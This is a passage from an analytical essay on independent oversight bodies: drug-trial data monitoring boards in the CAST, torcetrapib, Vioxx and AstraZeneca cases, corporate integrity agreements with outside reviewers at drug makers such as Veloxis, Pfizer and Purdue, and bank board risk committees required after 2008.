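The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. The trial's enrolment target was 4,400 heart attack survivors who had extra beats but few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs. Patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial and were randomly assigned either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo.

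*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, recounts that the trial's board first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. The investigators had planned a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, because demonstrating harm was not their main aim. The board asked for stronger proof of benefit and added an advisory limit for harm, which its members did not expect to need.

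In September 1988 the board saw its first results. In one group 19 of 571 patients had died suddenly, compared with 3 of 576 in the other. The report labeled the groups Drug X and Drug Y because the members had chosen to stay partly blind to remain objective. They could have asked which was which but decided not to. The 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number they expected by the end of the trial, and the members agreed to meet again in six months.

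The trial's coordinating centre, which summarised the data every month, warned the institute in late January 1989 that the results had become more extreme. In a conference call on 2 March, the board learned that the group with 19 deaths was taking the drugs. It asked for checks on the treatment codes and a search for deaths that hospitals had not yet reported, then met again in mid-April. By then, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). The board recommended stopping both drugs and told the institute the same day. The institute ended that part of the trial, and the public soon heard the results because so many patients outside the trial were taking the drugs.

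The September figures had already crossed the board's limit for harm. But some hospitals had been slow to report deaths, and the complete count for that date was 22 to 10, which would not have crossed it. DeMets and Friedman think a board that stopped the trial on the first count would have been in a very awkward position once the evidence weakened. Doctors who believed in the drugs might also have carried on prescribing them.

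This is a good defence of the decision not to stop in September, but a weaker defence of staying blind and planning to wait six months. If the members had known that the 19 deaths were among patients taking the drugs, they could have asked for the missing reports at once and met again within weeks. Instead, they depended on the coordinating centre to alert them. The FDA's later advice that boards should know which treatment each group is receiving looks sensible in light of this case.

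The board thought it was too soon to judge moricizine, so that part of the trial continued with a new design. Patients now received either moricizine or a placebo from the start, including the first two weeks, when doctors checked whether the drug suppressed their extra heartbeats. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly on moricizine in those two weeks and three on placebo, and the board recommended stopping. Under the old design, everyone took a drug during this period, so there would have been no placebo group for comparison.

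### Torcetrapib: a decision in one morning

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol. Its main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and half took atorvastatin with a placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) gives the planned average follow-up as 4.5 years. Pfizer hired the monitoring board, which reviewed the results every month.

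On Thursday 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, said publicly that torcetrapib could be one of the most important developments in heart disease for decades. The next evening, the monitors called to recommend stopping the trial. Eighty-two patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. As Berenson reported in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (2006), senior executives were on a conference call by 8 a.m. on Saturday and decided within three hours to stop the trial. They announced the decision that night, writing off an investment of nearly $1 billion. Pfizer also stopped every other torcetrapib trial and abandoned the drug (Pfizer, 2006).

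Kindler's remarks suggest that the blinding worked, since an executive who knew about the deaths would have been foolish to praise the drug to investors the day before. Pfizer also had some reassurance, because the board had officially told it a month earlier that there was no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007).

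Torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% within a year, as its designers intended. But Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, calculated that it also increased the risk of death by 58% and of major cardiovascular events by 25%. They could not establish why. The true increase in the risk of death could plausibly have been anywhere from 14% to 119%, so the board had acted well before anyone could measure the danger precisely.

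Pfizer gave up torcetrapib, its most promising drug, on the advice of a board that it had hired and could have overruled. But refusing the advice would probably not have saved the drug, because Pfizer needed the FDA's approval to sell it and could not have hidden the deaths from the agency. Pfizer also had reason to fear lawsuits like those Merck was already facing over Vioxx, which Merck had sold for years. The case therefore shows that a board can give a sponsor a warning it has strong reasons to follow, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens when the sponsor could gain by ignoring the warning.

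### Vioxx: a board that let the trial continue

Merck's VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach and gut, and the drug caused about half as much serious damage there as naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of painkillers, points out that nobody in the trial took a placebo.

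The board learned in November 1999 that 79 of about 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. According to the minutes quoted in *Timeline* (2007), a history of the drug by the American public radio network NPR, "while the trends are disconcerting, the numbers of events are small." The members voted to continue and to meet again a month later. In December they heard that the risk on Vioxx was still twice as high as on naproxen. They voted to continue again but decided that Merck should prepare a plan for analysing the heart results before the trial ended. The board's chairman, Michael Weinblatt, drafted a letter to the company about the plan with a Merck statistician.

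The numbers were not especially small compared with those that worried other boards. A simple z-score for each case gives a rough comparison, though it ignores the adjustments for repeated looks at the data.

| Trial and date | Events on the drug | Events in the comparison group | Approximate z-score | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, September 1988 | 19 sudden deaths | 3 | 3.5 | Continue |
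| CAST, April 1989 | 56 deaths | 22 | 3.9 | Stop two drugs |
| VIGOR, November 1999 | 79 deaths or serious heart problems | 41 | 3.5 | Continue |
| ILLUMINATE, December 2006 | 82 deaths | 51 | 2.7 | Stop |

Chance was therefore an unlikely explanation for the VIGOR figures. A better defence of the board is that naproxen, the comparison drug, might protect the heart, as aspirin does. Vioxx might then be harmless, and the trial had no placebo group that could show whether it was. Even so, patients on Vioxx were having more heart trouble than they would have had on naproxen, which was already on the market. The board had to weigh that against the gut damage that Vioxx prevented, and deaths and serious heart problems arguably deserved more weight than the board gave them, judging by its minutes.

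The board's independence was also in doubt. NPR found in 2006 that a Merck employee had attended all its meetings, including the private deliberations, and had written the minutes. Weinblatt had also made a consulting deal with Merck and served briefly on one of its advisory boards. Curt Furberg, a clinical trials expert at Wake Forest University, said the deal could look like a reward for loyalty. Weinblatt replied that he deeply resented any suggestion of a conflict, because the board had already finished its work.

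Weinblatt's reply answers the charge that he was on Merck's advisory board while judging its trial. But a board member who hopes for consulting work may be lenient with a company before any contract exists. For this reason, the NRC originally barred Little Harbor from working for Millstone's owner for a year. There is no evidence that such hopes influenced Weinblatt.

The employee's presence was the more basic fault, because it gave Merck a way to learn the interim results and could have made members less frank. A sponsor's presence does not always prevent a board from acting, however. In PROMISE, a trial of the heart drug milrinone, the sponsor's representatives also sat through the board's deliberations, yet in October 1990 the board recommended stopping the trial because the drug was reducing survival.

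Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of all the major drugs in this class, defended the VIGOR board. When the trade magazine Pharm Exec asked him about three heart attacks missing from the published results, he said that the board itself had decided to examine heart problems and had set the cut-off date for counting them. His account makes the board look more attentive than its critics suggest, but asking for a later analysis did not help patients who were still taking the drug.

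The trial ended in March 2000, so stopping it in December would have spared participants about three months of treatment. The public waited much longer, because the drug's label did not change until April 2002. Merck had given the FDA the final results, which showed about five times as many heart attacks on Vioxx, in June 2000. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after the board of another trial recommended ending it. Nissen (2006) explains in *ADAPT* that this other trial tested Vioxx against a placebo for preventing colon polyps, so a protective effect of naproxen could not account for the extra heart problems.

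### AstraZeneca and the outdated figures

In AstraZeneca's American trial of its Covid-19 vaccine, the board objected to what the company told the public. The trial had 32,449 adult participants in the United States, Chile and Peru, and about twice as many received the vaccine as a placebo, according to the Global Autoimmune Institute's *NIH Releases Statement Regarding AstraZeneca Vaccine* (2021).

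On Monday 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic disease. BioSpace's *U.S. Officials* reports that the analysis included 141 cases. Late that night the board told AstraZeneca that the company might have used outdated information. It also told two government agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and BARDA, which funds vaccines and treatments for emergencies. NIAID made the concern public soon after midnight and urged the company to work with the board on releasing current figures. The board's letter put efficacy at 69% to 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021).

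AstraZeneca replied that the 79% figure came from a planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February. It had also preliminarily assessed the fuller data and found the results consistent, as HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021) reports. Later that week the company published an updated figure of 76%.

Fixing a cut-off date in advance is normal, and it stops a company from choosing the day on which its product looks best. But this cut-off was almost five weeks old, and AstraZeneca already had some idea of what the later data showed, which it could have mentioned in the announcement. The updated figure was lower than the company's first one and slightly higher than the board's range.

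The board could bypass AstraZeneca because it did not work for the company alone. WITF (2021), a Pennsylvania public broadcaster, describes it as an independent group within NIAID. The government was also helping to pay for the trial, so it made sense for the board to complain to government officials. Little Harbor similarly reported to the company and the NRC at the same time at Millstone. The VIGOR board, by contrast, wrote to a Merck executive about its concerns.

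NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, told STAT that he was "sort of stunned" and called the board's letter "a rather harsh note", according to IFLScience. Publicizing a dispute over a few percentage points could have frightened people away from a vaccine that worked well by both the company's and the board's figures. NIAID could have given the company a day to correct the announcement first. But newspapers around the world were already printing the 79% figure, and if the board's doubts had leaked later, people might have trusted both the company and the government less.

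### How common and how independent boards are

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to ordinary trials. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a study of protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada from 2000 to 2003, 29% of which included a monitoring board. It puts the figure at about 40% for trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry. Many of the other trials would not need a board, because they are short or carry little risk.

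Trials in children are more worrying. The FDA advises considering a board for them, but earlier research found that published reports seldom mentioned one, as Machado, Mainoli and colleagues note in *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (2023). Some of those trials may have had boards that the researchers did not report.

The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* defines independence more broadly than the FDA does, requiring that nobody involved in the trial can unfairly influence board members, even indirectly. A registry entry that lists a board cannot show whether its members meet this standard.

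*Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports interviews with 22 experienced board members from Africa, the Americas, South Asia and the UK. Many described recruitment as somewhat exclusive, and only one had received training for the role. Recruiting through personal contacts can find capable people, but it favours those whom sponsors and investigators already know. The sample was small and chosen for variety, so it cannot show how often this leads to biased advice.

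There is even less evidence about whether sponsors follow their boards' recommendations. According to teaching slides from the University of Washington, sponsors "almost always" accept them, which is probably right but is not a count. Counting would be difficult because boards deliberate in private and most of their recommendations are to continue the trial. Accepting those does not show how a sponsor would respond to an unwelcome recommendation.

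Trials of harmful treatments are a little more informative. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, presents nine trials that found evidence of harm, eight of which ended early. However, the editors chose these trials for a book of lessons, and a sponsor that had ignored its board would be unlikely to disclose it.

### The case against stopping early

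Trials stopped early because a drug appears to work tend to overestimate its benefit. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* explains that the apparent benefit rises and falls by chance as results come in, and a board is most likely to stop a trial when it happens to be high. If the trial had continued, the estimate would probably have fallen closer to the true value.

To pass the limit for benefit at its first look, the invented heart drug trial needed 46 or fewer deaths on the drug, against 100 on placebo, a reduction of at least 54%. If the drug really prevents 30% of deaths, the few trials that pass this very strict limit and stop there will greatly overstate its benefit. At the second look, with 200 deaths on placebo, 142 on the drug would be few enough, a reduction of 29%.

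Real trials show the same pattern. Those that stop early for benefit overestimate the relative benefit by about 30% on average, according to *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*. Montori and colleagues reviewed 143 such trials, as summarised in *The orthopaedic trauma literature*. Half had stopped after 66 or fewer outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks, and the median reduction in risk was 47%. Trials with fewer events reported larger effects. Leading medical journals published 92 of the 143, so many doctors will have seen the inflated figures.

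The ethical reply is that investigators stop a trial when they believe it would be wrong to keep giving patients the inferior treatment. Patients in the placebo group did not volunteer to die so that doctors could have a more precise estimate. If the board has followed its stopping limits, the drug probably works, even if less well than it seems, and patients both inside and outside the trial could die while investigators wait for a better estimate.

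That argument is convincing for a treatment that clearly prevents deaths in a large trial. It is much weaker for a trial with 66 events, especially if most are mild, because doctors need to know whether the benefit is large enough to justify the side effects and the price. Some researchers seem to agree, since they start or continue trials of the same question after another team has stopped its own. A board can reduce the problem by refusing to stop a trial for benefit until it has seen a minimum number of events. Doctors should also assume that the true effect is smaller than the published one.

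Early figures can exaggerate harm too, as they did in CAST before the late reports arrived. This matters most for drugs such as painkillers, which have other benefits to weigh against the danger. Nissen criticised the organisers of ADAPT, a trial of anti-inflammatory drugs for preventing Alzheimer's disease, for ending it early without following rigorous procedures. The trial's data on heart problems were then impossible to interpret reliably.

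## Corporate integrity agreements and independent reviewers in drug companies

Corporate integrity agreements are contracts, usually lasting five years, that follow fraud settlements. A typical fraud case might involve a company paying doctors to prescribe its product. The agreements mostly cover how companies sell their drugs, whereas a monitoring board tracks a drug's effects on patients in a trial. An outside firm, called an independent review organization, tests the company's compliance.

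### The bargain

The Office of Inspector General in the US Department of Health and Human Services polices fraud against Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, and Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. It can exclude a company from these and all other federal health programmes. The office's overview, *Corporate Integrity Agreements*, explains that a company accepts compliance duties under these agreements, and in return the office agrees not to seek its exclusion. The company typically doesn't admit liability.

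GAO's *Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements to Protect the Integrity* (2018) examined all 652 agreements that the inspector general made between July 2005 and July 2017, including simpler ones for small practices. All but 33 accompanied a settlement with the Justice Department, which negotiates the settlement amount separately. More than half were with hospitals, nursing homes and small medical practices. Drug makers signed only about 6% of the agreements but accounted for $11.8 billion of the $19.2 billion in settlements.

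A company may refuse to sign a corporate integrity agreement, as Negril Incorporated did in September 2026. The inspector general can then seek to exclude it, audit it more closely, or keep the option of excluding it later.

### Why exclusion is hard to use

Exclusion stops federal programmes from paying for anything the company sells. A drug maker would lose its sales to Medicare and Medicaid patients, a loss few companies could afford. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG* (2012) quotes a USA Today report that the largest drug makers had paid at least $8 billion in fraud fines over a decade and kept doing business with the government because they were often the only suppliers of critical products. If the inspector general excluded the sole maker of a cancer drug, Medicare patients would have to pay for it themselves or go without. The threat of exclusion is therefore least credible against the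 makers of the most important drugs.

According to GAO, the inspector general must exclude a company convicted of certain crimes, including paying illegal kickbacks. Large companies have avoided exclusion by having a related company plead guilty. In 2007 an affiliate, Purdue Frederick, pleaded guilty over the marketing of Purdue Pharma's opioid OxyContin, and in 2009 a Pfizer subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn, pleaded guilty over a painkiller. In both cases the main company went on selling drugs to federal programmes.

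### How the reviewer gets the job

The company chooses and pays its independent review organization, much as polluting factories in Gujarat once hired their own auditors. According to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*, the inspector general keeps no list of recommended reviewers and won't say which are best qualified. The office normally has 30 days to object after the company names its choice, and can ask for a replacement later if it doubts the reviewer's work or independence. The company cannot charge the reviewer's fee to the government. GAO gives the fee as an example of a cost that federal programmes do not cover.

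The test of independence comes from GAO's auditing standards, the Yellow Book. These standards treat reviewing one's own work as a threat to an auditor's independence, so a consultant that designed a company's compliance system would have trouble qualifying to review it. They do not stop an auditor from accepting a fee from the organisation it audits. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreements Compliance Resources* lists further guidance on reviewers' independence that the inspector general issued in 2010 and 2016.

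The firms with the most agreements were Ernst & Young with 26, PwC with 23 and FTI Consulting with 22, according to a supplement by GAO (2018). But two-thirds of the 173 reviewers had only one. A firm that expects to do the job once has little reason to protect its reputation with the inspector general, and may care more about a client with other work to offer. The large firms need to stay acceptable to the inspector general to keep getting this work, but they also have more to sell to the companies they review.

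Reviewers read the company's policies and study how it carries them out (a systems review), and they check a sample of individual payments or decisions (a transactions review). At a hospital, the sample is typically 100 bills that the government has paid, and the reviewer uses the medical records to check whether each treatment was necessary and correctly billed. A second reviewer could repeat the check and compare results, as the inspectors in Gujarat did with emission readings. Drug companies don't usually bill Medicare for treating patients, so their reviewers must look for less obvious signs of fraud.

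### Veloxis, August 2026

Veloxis Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, makes Envarsus XR, a drug that stops the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney. HHS OIG's *Veloxis Pharmaceuticals Agrees to Pay Over $46M* (2026) announced a settlement of allegations that the company had paid kickbacks to increase prescriptions and purchases of the drug. Veloxis admitted liability for paying hospital staff and specialty pharmacies. It avoided a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors postpone prosecution while the company meets certain terms.

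HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with Veloxis runs for five years from 7 August 2026. An independent reviewer must review transactions every year and examine the company's systems in the first and fourth years, and again in any other year when they change materially. The systems review covers 21 topics, including how sales staff answer questions about unapproved uses of a drug and whether bonuses encourage them to promote it improperly.

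| What the reviewer examines | How much | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Call plans, which list the doctors and institutions that sales staff should visit | 50 names from each plan | Whether Veloxis followed its own criteria for choosing them |
| Talks, consulting and other paid work by doctors | 70 activities in the first year, at least 45 of them speaker programmes | Whether there was a contract, a standard rate of pay and a documented need, and whether Veloxis used the work |
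| The company's own audits | Five a year from the second year, chosen by the inspector general | Whether the audit suited the risk and Veloxis fixed what it found |
| Extra topics | Up to three a year, chosen by the inspector general | Whatever the inspector general asks |

If a call plan for Envarsus XR included a dermatologist, the reviewer would check whether the company's criteria allowed it. Much of this review compares the company's conduct with its own rules. The same approach may have led the nuclear auditors in Lochbaum's study to miss faulty procedures. The systems review partly makes up for this, because the reviewer can recommend better rules.

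Veloxis must give the reviewer access to all the records and staff it needs for these reviews, which is narrower than the unrestricted access to the site that Millstone's overseers had. Veloxis sends the reviewer's reports to the inspector general as part of its annual report, up to 60 days after the year ends, so it can see and discuss drafts first. But it must keep those drafts, and the inspector general can ask for them, so a company that persuaded its reviewer to remove a criticism would leave evidence.

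The agreement also requires every director to sign an annual resolution that the board has made a "reasonable inquiry" and believes the compliance programme is effective. If the directors cannot sign, they must explain why and what they are doing about it. Senior managers, including the head of sales, certify their own departments. Veloxis must also set up a scheme to recover up to three years of performance pay from executives involved in serious misconduct.

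Most types of breach of the agreement carry fines of up to $2,500 a day, and a false statement to the inspector general carries a fine of up to $50,000. A company could owe $75,000 for submitting its annual report 30 days late, or $912,500 for ignoring one requirement for a year, which is about 2% of what Veloxis paid to settle the case. These fines are too small to deter a profitable fraud, but they could persuade a company to submit its paperwork on time.

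The more serious sanction is exclusion for up to five years for each "material breach". Such breaches include failing to hire a reviewer, lying to the inspector general, and repeating a violation that has already led to a demand for penalties. Veloxis would have 20 days to respond to a notice of breach. If the inspector general still decided to exclude it, the company could ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, where it would have to prove that it had complied. It could then appeal to a board in the health department, but it has given up the right to take the dispute to court.

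### The board's own adviser

Veloxis's board must also hire a compliance expert, who answers to the directors. The independent review organization looks at particular systems and transactions, whereas the expert judges whether the whole compliance programme works, once for the first year and again for the fourth. The board must reply in writing to the expert's report with a plan for acting on any recommendations, and both documents go to the inspector general.

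The expert cannot work for Veloxis in any other role or have a past relationship with it that would make a reasonable person doubt the expert's objectivity. The agreement gives the inspector general a 30-day veto over the reviewer's appointment but not over the expert's. Veloxis's directors choose the expert, who may have to criticise their oversight.

The inspector general introduced a new model for corporate integrity agreements in 2026. *Inside OIG's New CIA Template* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a presentation that April based on an agreement with Kinex Medical Company, and calls an expert for the board a standard requirement. *OIG Overhauls Corporate Integrity Agreements*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says that every agreement must now include one, but RACmonitor's *The Chilling Effect of the New CIAs* says that some will not. The inspector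 general's agreement with Veloxis requires an expert, but it binds only Veloxis. A company negotiating an agreement now would be safest to expect the requirement.

The Kinex and Veloxis agreements each require at least one director who is not an owner, employee or executive. Arnold & Porter notes that some private companies previously had only insiders on their boards. A single outside director can easily be outvoted but will hear what the expert and the compliance officer tell the board. The compliance officer must have direct access to the directors and may not report to the company's lawyers or finance staff. Under the Kinex agreement, the board must meet the officer at least every quarter with no other employees present. The Veloxis agreement mentions private meetings only as an example of good oversight.

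Companies and their reviewers must now also disclose whether they used generative AI to prepare their reports, and confirm that they checked the results.

### How often the inspector general enforces agreements

The inspector general has a small staff to monitor these agreements. Skadden's *10 Steps To Modernizing Corporate Integrity* (2018) estimated that about 250 were open at any one time. According to GAO, a team of eight monitored most of them, with help from other lawyers in the office. Officials made 211 site visits between 2005 and 2017, each lasting about a day or a day and a half, covering fewer than a quarter of the agreements GAO examined. For the rest, the government relied on what companies and their reviewers submitted.

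GAO found that the inspector general had demanded penalties only 41 times, and the median penalty was $18,000. The inspector general had sent ten notices of material breach, half of them to a single company, and had excluded four organisations, none of them drug makers, for failing to keep their agreements. Officials told GAO that most companies complied and that the most common failing was a late report or review.

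The small number of penalties could mean that the agreements work well or that nobody is looking hard enough. One case supports the first view. Reviews required by a hospice company's agreement, along with visits from the inspector general, revealed that the company had kept billing Medicare incorrectly and failed to fix the problem. It paid a penalty of more than $3 million, a record at the time. However, the case depended on bills that could be checked against patients' records, and a disguised kickback to a doctor is harder to spot.

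The inspector general has carried out its threat to exclude some health-care providers. It excluded a chain of children's dental clinics in 2014 after five notices of breach over nearly two years. It was tougher still with a provider called Oglethorpe in 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements* reports that Oglethorpe had broken a 2021 agreement by knowingly keeping Medicare overpayments. The company and three executives accepted exclusion for ten years. Excluding a drug company could harm patients more, because they can usually go to another dentist or hospital but may have no substitute for a patented drug.

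### What the companies complained about

In 2012 the inspector general published a report on a roundtable with drug companies bound by these agreements. According to Law360's *Takeaways From HHS Pharma Compliance Roundtable* (2012), the report was generally favourable to the companies' efforts and implicitly accepted two of their complaints, that the agreements cost a great deal to follow and were too rigid.

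The complaint about rigidity was reasonable, since a fixed checklist may keep staff busy with risks the company no longer has. The inspector general has since relaxed some rules. According to RACmonitor, a company can now propose its own training plan instead of providing a set number of hours on set topics. Veloxis may ask to use its internal audits in place of some of the reviewer's work on extra topics, though the reviewer would have to verify them. But a company still cannot normally end its agreement early by behaving well.

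Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large drug makers. Their settlements averaged more than $300 million per agreement, according to GAO, and the expense of an agreement helps deter fraud. Small companies have more reason to object, because they need many of the same policies, committees and reviews as large ones.

### Pfizer and Purdue

The strongest evidence against these agreements is that some companies signed one and then got into trouble again. GAO's supplement lists 15 organisations with more than one agreement between 2005 and 2017, and five whose agreements the inspector general extended because of new settlements. CVS Caremark is on both lists. Six of the 19 organisations are drug makers: Pfizer, Merck, Sanofi-Aventis, Novartis, Bayer and Serono. That is almost a third, although drug makers signed only about 6% of all agreements.

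The comparison is somewhat unfair to them. A large drug company has many products and thousands of employees, any of whom might break the rules or report someone who has. Officials told GAO that repeat agreements usually involved different parts of a large business. A new settlement can also cover conduct that predates the first agreement.

Pfizer can use that defence for only part of its record. In 2004 it signed a corporate integrity agreement after its subsidiary Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to promoting the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses. Much of that conduct predated Pfizer's purchase of the company. In 2009 Pfizer paid $2.3 billion to settle allegations that it had also promoted four other drugs improperly, and signed another agreement. One of the four was Lyrica, which went on sale in 2005, so any improper promotion by its sales staff took place while the 2004 agreement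 was in force and an outside reviewer was monitoring the company.

Pfizer signed another five-year agreement in 2018. According to Citeline's *Pfizer Agrees To Oversight Of Charitable Assistance Programs In DOJ Settlement*, the company settled claims that it had used a charity to cover Medicare patients' share of the cost of three of its drugs. This practice differed from promoting drugs for unapproved uses. Pfizer may have become more careful about what its sales staff told doctors while a problem grew in an area that got less attention.

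Purdue Pharma's record is worse. It signed a five-year corporate integrity agreement in 2007, when Purdue Frederick admitted misleading doctors about the risk of addiction to OxyContin. In 2020 Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three federal crimes. It admitted that from May 2007 until at least March 2017 it had misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to keep its opioids off the illegal market, and that it had kept marketing them to more than 100 doctors and other providers it had good reason to suspect of diverting the drugs. It also admitted that from 2009 it had used its speaker programme to pay two doctors to write more prescriptions.

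The deception therefore continued throughout the five-year agreement, and the payments to the two doctors began about two years into it. It is unclear from the plea whether the reviewer saw warning signs.

A larger sample might not have helped much. Suppose a company holds 1,000 speaker events a year, and ten are bribes. A reviewer who picks 45 at random each year has a 37% chance of including at least one of the ten in a single year, and about a 90% chance over five years. But the reviewer may not recognise the bribe, because it can have a signed contract, a standard fee and a form explaining why the company needed the event.

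Purdue's and Pfizer's agreements failed to prevent further serious misconduct. These cases cannot show how often such agreements fail, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them, and when an agreement prevents a fraud, there is no case to study.

### The case that marketing changed

Defenders of the agreements can point to practices that companies had to adopt. At Veloxis, compliance staff must spend whole days accompanying sales representatives on visits to doctors, and must attend at least 35 speaker programmes a year, or 10% of them if that is more. The company must set speakers' fees in advance at a fair market rate. These measures make it harder to pass off a bribe as a lecture fee, and they give sales representatives a reason to be careful, because compliance staff might attend any event.

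GlaxoSmithKline's agreement addressed the motive more directly. After a $3 billion settlement in 2012, the company had to stop basing its American sales representatives' pay on sales in their own territories. It followed this rule for years without concluding that it was good for business, and in 2019, about two years after the agreement was due to end, it brought back sales-linked bonuses for some of its staff. Veloxis's board must approve a plan before the end of the fourth year for what will happen to the company's compliance programme after its agreement expires, but that plan could drop much of the programme.

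The agreements may also influence companies that never sign one. The inspector general publishes them, and Arnold & Porter says the office uses them to tell the whole industry what it expects. The firm advises its clients to compare their programmes with the new model. This wider influence is probably the best argument for the agreements, since copying a rule costs a company much less than settling a fraud case. But the influence is hard to test, and Veloxis paid kickbacks even though agreements with other drug makers had been public for years.

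### Promotion, not drug safety

These reviews don't assess whether a company's drugs are safe. The Veloxis agreement covers promotion, payments to doctors, dealings with specialty pharmacies, and some research and publishing after a drug is on the market. The reviewer doesn't inspect factories, analyse side effects or decide whether a trial should continue. The review may protect patients indirectly, since a company that promotes a drug for an unapproved use exposes people to its risks without good evidence that it will help them. The inspector general uses a separate kind of agreement when fraud has affected the quality of care. GAO describes one in which an independent monitor examined how the organisation responded to problems with patients' treatment.

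In 2011, seven years after Vioxx left the market, Merck signed a corporate integrity agreement as part of a settlement over how it had promoted the painkiller.

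## Board risk committees required of banks after 2008

The risk committee of a large American bank consists of the company's own directors. With the rest of the board, they can dismiss the chief executive, which no nuclear review board or drug company's outside reviewer can do. But directors owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders, who can profit from risks that would hurt other people.

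### What boards missed before the crisis

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the 2008 crisis. In its *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), the commission named "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" at many large firms as a key cause. Merrill Lynch's top managers discovered late that the firm held $55 billion of supposedly super-safe mortgage securities, which later lost billions. Citigroup's chief executive and Robert Rubin, chair of the board's executive committee, told the commission that they first learned of a similar $43 billion exposure in September 2007.

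A bank's risk committee did not necessarily do much. Grant Kirkpatrick of the OECD noted in *The Corporate Governance Lessons from the Financial Crisis* (2009) that Lehman Brothers' committee met only twice a year in 2006 and 2007. Bear Stearns set up a full risk committee shortly before it failed.

Banking supervisors from five countries compared eleven large firms in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). The firms that coped best had shared information across their businesses, and some had spotted the danger as early as mid-2006. This suggested that somebody on the board needed to look at the whole firm's risks and get regular information about them. In 2009 Senators Charles Schumer and Maria Cantwell proposed that every listed company have a risk committee made up entirely of independent directors. Congress adopted a narrower version in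 the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010.

### Which companies need a committee

Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act is meant to reduce the danger that a large financial company's failure would pose to the country's financial stability. As the U.S. Code stood in 2014, section 165(h) directed the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to require a risk committee at every publicly traded bank holding company (a company that owns one or more banks) with at least $10 billion in assets. The committee had to oversee risk across the whole company and include at least one risk management expert. Congress let the Fed decide how many members should be independent.

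The Fed set the requirement for board risk committees in 2014 in a rule called Regulation YY. Congress raised the asset threshold for the requirement to $50 billion in 2018, and the Fed changed its rule to match in 2019. The 2018 law also raised the general threshold for the stricter standards in section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act from $50 billion to $250 billion, but let the Fed apply them to banks with at least $100 billion (Federal Reserve, 2026).

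Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, a holding company must have a risk committee by the start of the ninth quarter after its average assets reach $50 billion. A fast-growing company therefore has about two years to set one up, though it may need the committee most during that time. The rule also covers companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange.

A parallel section of the Code of Federal Regulations sets almost identical terms for companies with $100 billion or more, but also makes the committee responsible for liquidity risk, the danger that a bank won't have enough cash when depositors want their money back.

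### What the committee does

The committee approves and periodically reviews the company's risk management policies for its operations worldwide. It also oversees the systems that staff use to identify risks and to report and fix weaknesses. Those systems must take account of how the company sets managers' goals and pay.

The committee must deal only with risk, so a company cannot give the work to its audit committee. It reports directly to the full board, which approves its written charter. It must meet at least quarterly, twice as often as Lehman's did, and review a report from the chief risk officer at least once a quarter. It must also keep full records of its proceedings and decisions, so that if it approves a dangerous policy, Fed examiners can later find out who attended and what they had read.

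### The independent chair and the experienced member

Only the chair has to be independent, and must pass three tests:

1. The chair cannot be an officer or employee of the company, or have been one in the previous three years.
2. The chair cannot be an immediate relative of anyone who is an executive officer or was one in the previous three years.
3. At a listed company, the chair must count as an independent director under the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules. At an unlisted company, the Fed must be satisfied that the chair would meet a stock exchange's standards.

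The last test covers some financial ties. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, does not treat directors as independent if the company has paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve-month period within the past three years, not counting director fees and certain pensions. None of the tests excludes directors for being long-time friends of the chief executive.

At least one committee member must have experience in identifying, assessing and managing the risks of large, complex financial firms. This is slightly stricter than the statute, which accepts experience at any kind of large, complex firm. But the rule does not require that member to be independent, and the chair, who must be independent, needs no such experience. The rule would therefore allow a retired retail executive to chair a committee whose only expert was the bank's own president, though banks may well do better in practice.

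### The chief risk officer's two bosses

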